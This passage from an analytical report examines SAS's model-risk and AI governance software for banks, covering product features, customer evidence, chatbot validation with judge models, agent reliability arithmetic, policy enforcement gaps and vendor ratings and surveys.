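Changes in Model Manager can also start work in Model Risk Management, such as a new materiality assessment or approval. In SAS's example, updating or redeploying a model can immediately start a validation. If validation starts only when the new version is already in use, however, it comes too late for a material change, because the 2011 guidance called for validating such changes before use. It would be safer to start the review when the developer registers the new version, and to block deployment until someone approves it.

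The link covers only models registered in Model Manager. Staff still have to update entries for other models by hand or load the data from another system.

### Evidence from customers

Most evidence about how well the product works comes from SAS. Its undated brochure *Don’t Let Bad Models Sink Your Organization* claims 12 global systemically important banks as customers and more than 60 successful deployments, and advertises third place overall in the RiskTech100 2027 ranking by the analyst firm Chartis. That ranking covers risk technology in general, so it is weak evidence that banks with this product catch more faulty models.

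SAS's *How a financial firm improved model governance and cut risk* (2025) describes an institution that had no standard way to track model performance. The firm built an inventory, rated its models, set thresholds and connected data from its production systems. SAS reports that automated monitoring "significantly reduced operational risk" but doesn't name the firm or give figures, so the case is more useful as a description of how SAS thinks customers should use the product than as evidence of the product's effect.

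TD Bank, a SAS customer, has about 500 models in the United States. In SAS's *A model solution*, the bank's US model risk operations manager, Robert Rapacciuolo, says many business units had not realized their models needed oversight. His team used the software to classify and document the models, and built an attestation workflow from scratch. He says regulators who saw the system "went away happy with no further questions". His account suggests that the bank's records had improved, though it comes from a customer who agreed to appear in SAS's marketing.

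SAS's *Discover Financial Services improves efficiency, collaboration with centralized model risk management* has the most specific figures. Discover, a US card company and lender, registered about 500 users and recorded some 12,000 links among about 700 models. It cut the time needed to prepare data for the Federal Reserve's stress-test review from four or five weeks to less than one. Neither Discover's story nor TD Bank's includes the number of models that validators rejected or changed, which would be better evidence of effective challenge.

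The South African trade site IT-Online gives a less flattering account of a project at FirstRand, a banking group that had kept its model inventories in spreadsheets. FirstRand managed more than 400 "model risk instances". Ralf Mason, a project manager, said it quickly became clear that the standard product would not meet the bank's goals. The team wrote custom functions and reports and adapted the workflows, so the roll-out took longer than planned. The system went live in February 2017. FirstRand was still waiting for most of the benefits it described, but it had a full inventory of the credit models it used for regulatory capital, which had already helped with audits.

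## From bank models to AI governance software

SAS extended its model governance software to AI in steps. In April 2024, it offered a workflow based on the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute. The workflow assigned roles and collected the required documents. SAS later added forms for AI to Model Risk Management, and by October 2026 it also sold newer products called AI Governance Manager and AI Navigator.

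### AI forms in SAS Model Risk Management

SAS's *Why Banks Must Prioritize Model Governance in the Age of AI* (2025) describes two ready-made forms, one for AI systems in general and one for the European Union's AI Act. Reviewers use them to evaluate a system's ethical risks, regulatory compliance and readiness for use. The article does not list the questions on the forms.

The AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans some, such as those that use purposefully manipulative techniques, and sets strict rules for high-risk systems. Systems with transparency risks face lighter rules, and AI in video games faces none. SAS notes that a high-risk rating depends on the system's purpose, for example biometric identification. A useful form must therefore cover a system's purpose as well as how it works. The Act's high-risk list includes credit scoring of individuals, so a bank may need the EU form for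 an ordinary model.

In 2025, SAS also added separate records for policies, risks and controls to the product. In an example from SAS (2025), a bank worried about bias in a model sets up fairness audits as a control. Staff test whether people carry out the audits correctly and whether the audits work. A control that passes gets a certificate for a fixed period. A bank can also design its own form for reviewing AI models if it has a separate license.

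SAS argues for these tools with the story of an unnamed bank whose AI model approved small-business loans. Approval rates for minority-owned businesses fell, and nobody noticed until a regulatory audit. The bank had no formal monitoring, its documentation was out of date, and it had not revalidated the model for over a year. The 2011 guidance already covered all three failures. So for a machine learning model that produces a score, the main thing the old methods lack is a fairness test.

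### SAS AI Governance Manager

AI Governance Manager is for regulated organizations that want to manage generative AI and agents alongside their other models. SAS's product pages do not give a launch date. In May 2025, SAS was offering banks an AI governance product with SAS Model Risk Management "as its foundation". The current name was in use by 13 March 2026, when *Chartis names SAS a leader in AI governance solutions* (Mitchell, 2026) listed it among SAS's products.

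The new product almost certainly builds on the older one. SAS writes that it extends the capabilities of Model Risk Management, and SAS labels a screenshot of it "MRM AI use case". The feature list from SAS also keeps most of the bank process:

| Step | SAS Model Risk Management | SAS AI Governance Manager |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Models and the "non-models" that affect them | Also AI systems, agents and AI use cases |
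| Risk tier | Based on use, materiality and criticality | Based on business impact, regulatory exposure and governance requirements |
| Validation | Independent review, with findings and action plans | The same, plus challenger comparisons and tests of fairness and explainability |
| Approval | Workflows that customers can change | The same, with separation of duties as an advertised feature |

SAS is less clear about which product a bank needs. Its FAQ lists Model Risk Management for traditional and machine learning models, and AI Governance Manager for generative AI and agents. But SAS's *How Banks and Insurers Govern Traditional Models, Machine Learning, and GenAI Together* presents Model Risk Management alone as the way to govern all of them. A bank that already has the older product may want to ask what an AI Governance Manager license would add.

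### Language models in Model Manager

A large language model is trained on huge amounts of text and writes text in reply to a prompt. In SAS's current method, Model Manager stores a wrapper for the model. This short program sends the prompt to the model and returns the answer in a standard format. The model itself may run on a vendor's computers. According to SAS (2025), Model Manager tracks the wrapper's versions, controls who can use it and records where users have published it. The registration script in SAS's *Register & Publish LLMs* also takes the name of a responsible party.

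SAS (2025) demonstrates the method with a bank's customer-service chatbot. Before it answers, the chatbot looks up passages in documents about the bank's products, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The model card states the chatbot's purpose and warns that customers should not enter private information. It also links to five approved system prompts, the instructions that go to the model with each question. The bank has scored these prompts from 1 to 5 and uses the highest-scoring one.

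SAS evaluates the chatbot with DeepEval, a third-party Python package that uses a second language model to check whether each answer addresses the question and whether the chatbot made anything up. In the demonstration, the second model flags a question about home loans that the chatbot failed to answer.

SAS fixes this by switching to the prompt with a score of 4, which lacks a line telling the chatbot to say it has no expertise on questions unrelated to the bank. SAS then asks about home loans again, gets a useful answer and concludes that the chatbot is more accurate, but one better answer is weak evidence. Without the line, the chatbot may also give tax advice, or describe home loans from its general training instead of the bank's own documents. A validator should rerun the full set of test questions before approving the new prompt.

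By March 2026, SAS had automated deployment (SAS, 2026). The software registers the wrapper, packages it, starts it on a server and can send it a test prompt. This cut the work from half a day to about ten minutes. However, the test only confirms that the model responds, and the process has no approval stage. A data scientist can swap one language model for another by editing a list, which SAS calls "a parameter change, not a project". A bank should add an approval before deployment, because replacing the language model is one of the largest possible changes to a chatbot.

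### SAS AI Navigator and its policy packs

Unlike Model Manager and Model Risk Management, which start from the model, AI Navigator starts from a particular business use of AI, called a use case, and links it to the models, agents and policies involved. SAS announced it on 28 April 2026, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it would cover AI from experiment to retirement. SAS released it on 5 October as an online service that customers buy through Microsoft Marketplace (SAS, 2026). Customers need no other SAS software and can register AI that they built or bought.

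SAS gives the example of a company whose customer chatbot runs on Claude or Microsoft Copilot. At a bank, the records might look like this:

- **Use case:** answering customers' questions about home loans, with a manager in the mortgage department as owner.
- **Model:** Claude, which the bank buys from Anthropic.
- **Policies:** the bank's own ban on collecting account numbers in chats, and the AI Act's rule that people must know when they are dealing with a machine.
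- **Assessment:** the owner answers the questions for each policy, and someone in the risk group checks the answers before approving the launch.

SAS does not name an assessor in its example, so the last entry follows bank practice. If the bank also uses Claude to summarize complaints, it records a second use case with its own owner and risk class. This design is sensible because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. It also departs less from bank practice than it may seem to, because US regulators already judge a model's materiality partly by its purpose.

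The questions can come from a policy pack. According to *SAS launches AI Navigator for enterprise governance* (Lagonsin, 2026), the consulting firm Protiviti and the AI governance company Asenion supply packs with compliance guidelines, risk classifications and questions. Customers do not have to write each policy themselves. They should still compare the questions with the law, because ready-made tests can differ from the rules they are based on, as SAS's five tests for what counts as a model do.

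The inventory is only useful if it is nearly complete. Before the launch, SAS's *AI governance software you can trust* listed detection of "shadow AI" (tools that staff use without approval) among Navigator's functions, but did not explain how the detection works. If detection relies on staff to register their own tools, it will miss the ones they want to hide. Reggie Townsend, who leads AI governance at SAS, argues that the greatest danger to such a program is a tool too complex for anyone to use. That is a good reason to keep registration short, but reviewers then learn less about each use.

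Erasmus MC, a Dutch university hospital that runs an AI ethics lab with SAS, was an early tester of Navigator. Michel van Genderen, a physician there, told Lagonsin that he saw "real potential" in it for documenting and governing AI.

### Validating systems with open-ended answers

Inventory, ownership and approval are easy to apply to AI. A chatbot can have an owner and a review date just as a credit score can, and a manager can refuse to launch either. Validation is harder. The OCC's 2000 bulletin gave three ways to validate a model, and they do not work equally well for a chatbot.

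Independent review of the model's logic is only partly possible. Reviewers can read the wrapper, the prompt and the bank's documents, but vendors rarely let them see inside the model. Even if they could, reviewers could not tell from its billions of parameters why the chatbot gave a particular answer.

Comparing a model with others works well because SAS's wrappers give every model the same input and output format. A bank can give two models the same 500 questions and have staff grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. This shows which model is better, although both could make the same mistake.

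Comparing predictions with what later happened is the most difficult check. A borrower either defaults or does not, but two different answers to a question about home loans can both be good. An answer can also be true but leave out the one fee that matters to the customer. The bank can compare quoted interest rates with its price list and count complaints, but these checks catch only some of the errors.

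A judge model can grade far more answers than people can, but it also makes mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that the judge catches 90% of the wrong answers but also flags 5% of the correct ones. It flags 18 wrong answers and 49 correct ones, so about a quarter of its warnings are real:

18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 0.27

A dashboard would show an error rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true 2%. The bank needs people to grade a sample of answers so it can measure the judge's errors, and it should treat the judge as another model in its inventory.

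Detecting rare errors requires large samples. If staff check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no serious errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. At 100,000 answers a month, a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 1,000 serious errors. The same question can also produce different answers, so testers have to ask important questions repeatedly.

Such results apply only to the system that staff tested. Model Manager tracks changes to the wrapper, but the wrapper's version number stays the same if the vendor changes the model behind it. SAS's deployment example reduces this risk by calling a dated release of one OpenAI model. A bank should do the same where the vendor allows it, and rerun its tests when the vendor retires that release. Buyers of a finished assistant such as Copilot may have less control over when the model changes.

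Agents add another problem because they can act on their mistakes. Suppose that an agent needs 20 steps to process a refund and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it completes the whole task without one only 82% of the time:

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

A bank would therefore have to test both single answers and whole tasks, including what happens after a wrong step. It should also limit what the agent may do. In *Marinela Profi, SAS*, an interview with Daws (2026), Profi discusses permissions, data lineage, verification and human supervision as ways to govern agents. If an agent can move money, which a credit score cannot, a limit on the size of each payment may protect the bank more than another validation report.

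### Recording a policy and enforcing it

A bank can record a policy in Navigator that customers must not share account numbers with a chatbot, but customers might still share them. To enforce the policy, the bank needs software that checks each message while the chatbot is running.

In SAS's bank chatbot, every customer message first goes through SAS Intelligent Decisioning, a separate product that combines models and rules. A text model checks for sensitive information such as account numbers. If it finds any, a fixed rule triggers a warning not to share private details, and the message never reaches the language model. Another text model detects frustrated customers and adds an instruction for the language model to be more understanding.

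This arrangement has two gaps. Both text models examine the customer's message, so neither would stop a wrong answer from reaching the customer. The checks also work only for applications that go through SAS, so a developer who connects an application directly to the language model bypasses all of them.

SAS's descriptions of Navigator differ on whether it enforces policies or only records them. *Powering AI Governance* (2026), a release from SAS's German office, says that Navigator controls the agents and models behind a chatbot and ensures that their use meets regulatory requirements. SAS's *Product Roadmap* describes "lightweight governance" and "policy-aligned documentation", and *SAS tames AI chaos* (Bannier, 2026) likewise describes a tool for assessing compliance. SAS does not explain how Navigator would block a message or stop an agent, so a buyer should assume that it records policies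 and use other software to enforce them.

Some features of the older products also only record information. In Model Risk Management, a reviewer chooses a model's explainability rating from a list, according to SAS. Since July 2026, Model Manager users have been able to mark a model as awaiting approval, approved, rejected or retired. SAS's *A Model Card for Every Model* presents this status as documentation, so a bank should check whether someone can still publish a rejected model.

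The new control records could help a bank connect its policies with enforcement. For example, the bank could register the account-number check as a control, send the chatbot 200 messages containing invented account numbers each quarter, and record how many get through.

### The exclusion of generative AI from SR 26-2

The exclusion weakens the case for applying bank methods to generative AI and agents, because the regulators who know these methods best chose not to extend them. Banks have no direct supervisory reason to run a full model validation on a chatbot. They can skip back-testing reports for systems that make no predictions and use the time for tests that suit those systems.

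However, the exclusion leaves each bank to devise its own controls. Leung (2026) argues in *AI Risk Assessment Template* that two NIST frameworks and one from the US Treasury fill the gap. They can help a bank choose its controls, but NIST's frameworks are voluntary, and following them may not satisfy an examiner. Banks also remain liable for harm. Leung cites a student loan company that settled with the Massachusetts attorney general for $2.5 million in July 2025 over lending outcomes that disadvantaged some groups. The OCC's framework of November 2026 gives national banks another reason to keep good records of agents.

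SAS's best argument for using one system is that models depend on each other. A loan decision may combine a traditional default model, machine learning, an AI recommendation and a set of rules. If separate teams keep separate inventories, nobody may notice that the AI recommendation relies on a score that validators have restricted. This convincingly supports a shared inventory, but it does not show that everything in it should get the same tests.

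SAS admits that older governance assumed stable models that people could interpret, and that generative AI challenges this assumption. It responds by including AI-specific assessments in the same process. The process can ensure that someone reviews a chatbot on time, but a reviewer without a good test will learn little. Requiring full reviews of minor uses could also encourage staff to leave those uses out of the inventory.

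### Ratings and surveys

In January 2026, Chartis named SAS a category leader in AI governance after reviewing 28 vendors. Chartis' *AI Governance Solutions, 2025* (2026) gives these scores:

| Area | Score |
|---|---|
| Model management | 4.5 |
| Workflow | 4.2 |
| Governance | 4.0 |
| Data management | 4.0 |
| Dashboards | 4.0 |
| Model coverage | 3.9 |

Chartis calls the top two scores "best-in-class". SAS scored highest in model management, which Chartis attributes to the company's experience with model risk. It scored lowest in model coverage, which includes language models and agents. This suggests SAS's main strength is still its older business.

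Chartis used evaluation forms, customer surveys, expert interviews and vendor briefings. It scored each vendor's range of features separately from its market potential, which includes finances and growth strategy. None of this measures whether customers had fewer AI failures. Chartis published its review nine months before Navigator went on sale. It says it applies the same method "regardless of business relationships", but does not disclose in the SAS profile whether SAS paid for any of the work.

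The consultant Donald Farmer was less enthusiastic about SAS's April 2026 releases. In TechTarget's *Latest SAS capabilities focus on fostering reliable AI*, he said the company was doing real work but "from behind". He thought it had essentially caught up with the market, and expected the new tools to appeal mainly to existing customers.

SAS promotes Navigator with a survey it conducted with the research firm IDC. According to Lagonsin, organizations with strong trust management were 15 times more likely to report strong returns on AI. Bannier identifies the source as the *Data and AI Impact Report: The New Economics of Trust*. Neither gives the sample size, the survey questions or the percentages behind the ratio, which could be 45% against 3%, or 15% against 1%. Respondents also reported their own organizations' returns, so those proud of their AI program may rate both its governance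 and its returns highly.

Even an accurate ratio would not show that governance caused the returns. Imagine 100 companies with excellent data and staff, and 900 without. Suppose that 60% of the first group and 2% of the second report strong returns, and that governance makes no difference. If 90 of the strong companies and 45 of the others have good governance, the survey finds:

- With good governance: about 55 of 135 companies report strong returns, or 41%.
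- Without it: about 23 of 865 do, or 2.7%.

The ratio is 15 even though governance had no effect on any company. The causation could also be reversed, since a company that earns well from AI has more money to spend on governing it. A survey that followed the same companies before and after they adopted governance would be better evidence, especially if it compared them with similar companies that did not adopt it.

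SAS's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026), a survey of banks published on 22 October, says they expect to do so even if they can't explain the decisions. The headline is about expectations, so it does not show how many banks have given AI this authority. A month earlier, SAS's German office had publicized another SAS study with a headline saying that banks lead in AI governance. Both headlines could be true, since a bank can have better records than other companies and still plan to use systems it does not understand.

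No independent test appears to have measured whether AI governance software prevents failures. A bank could run a small test by planting 50 faulty use cases, such as a chatbot with an outdated price list or an agent with excessive payment rights, among its real submissions and counting how many its reviewers reject before launch. It could also estimate how much the software helps by running the test in some departments before they adopt it and in others afterwards.
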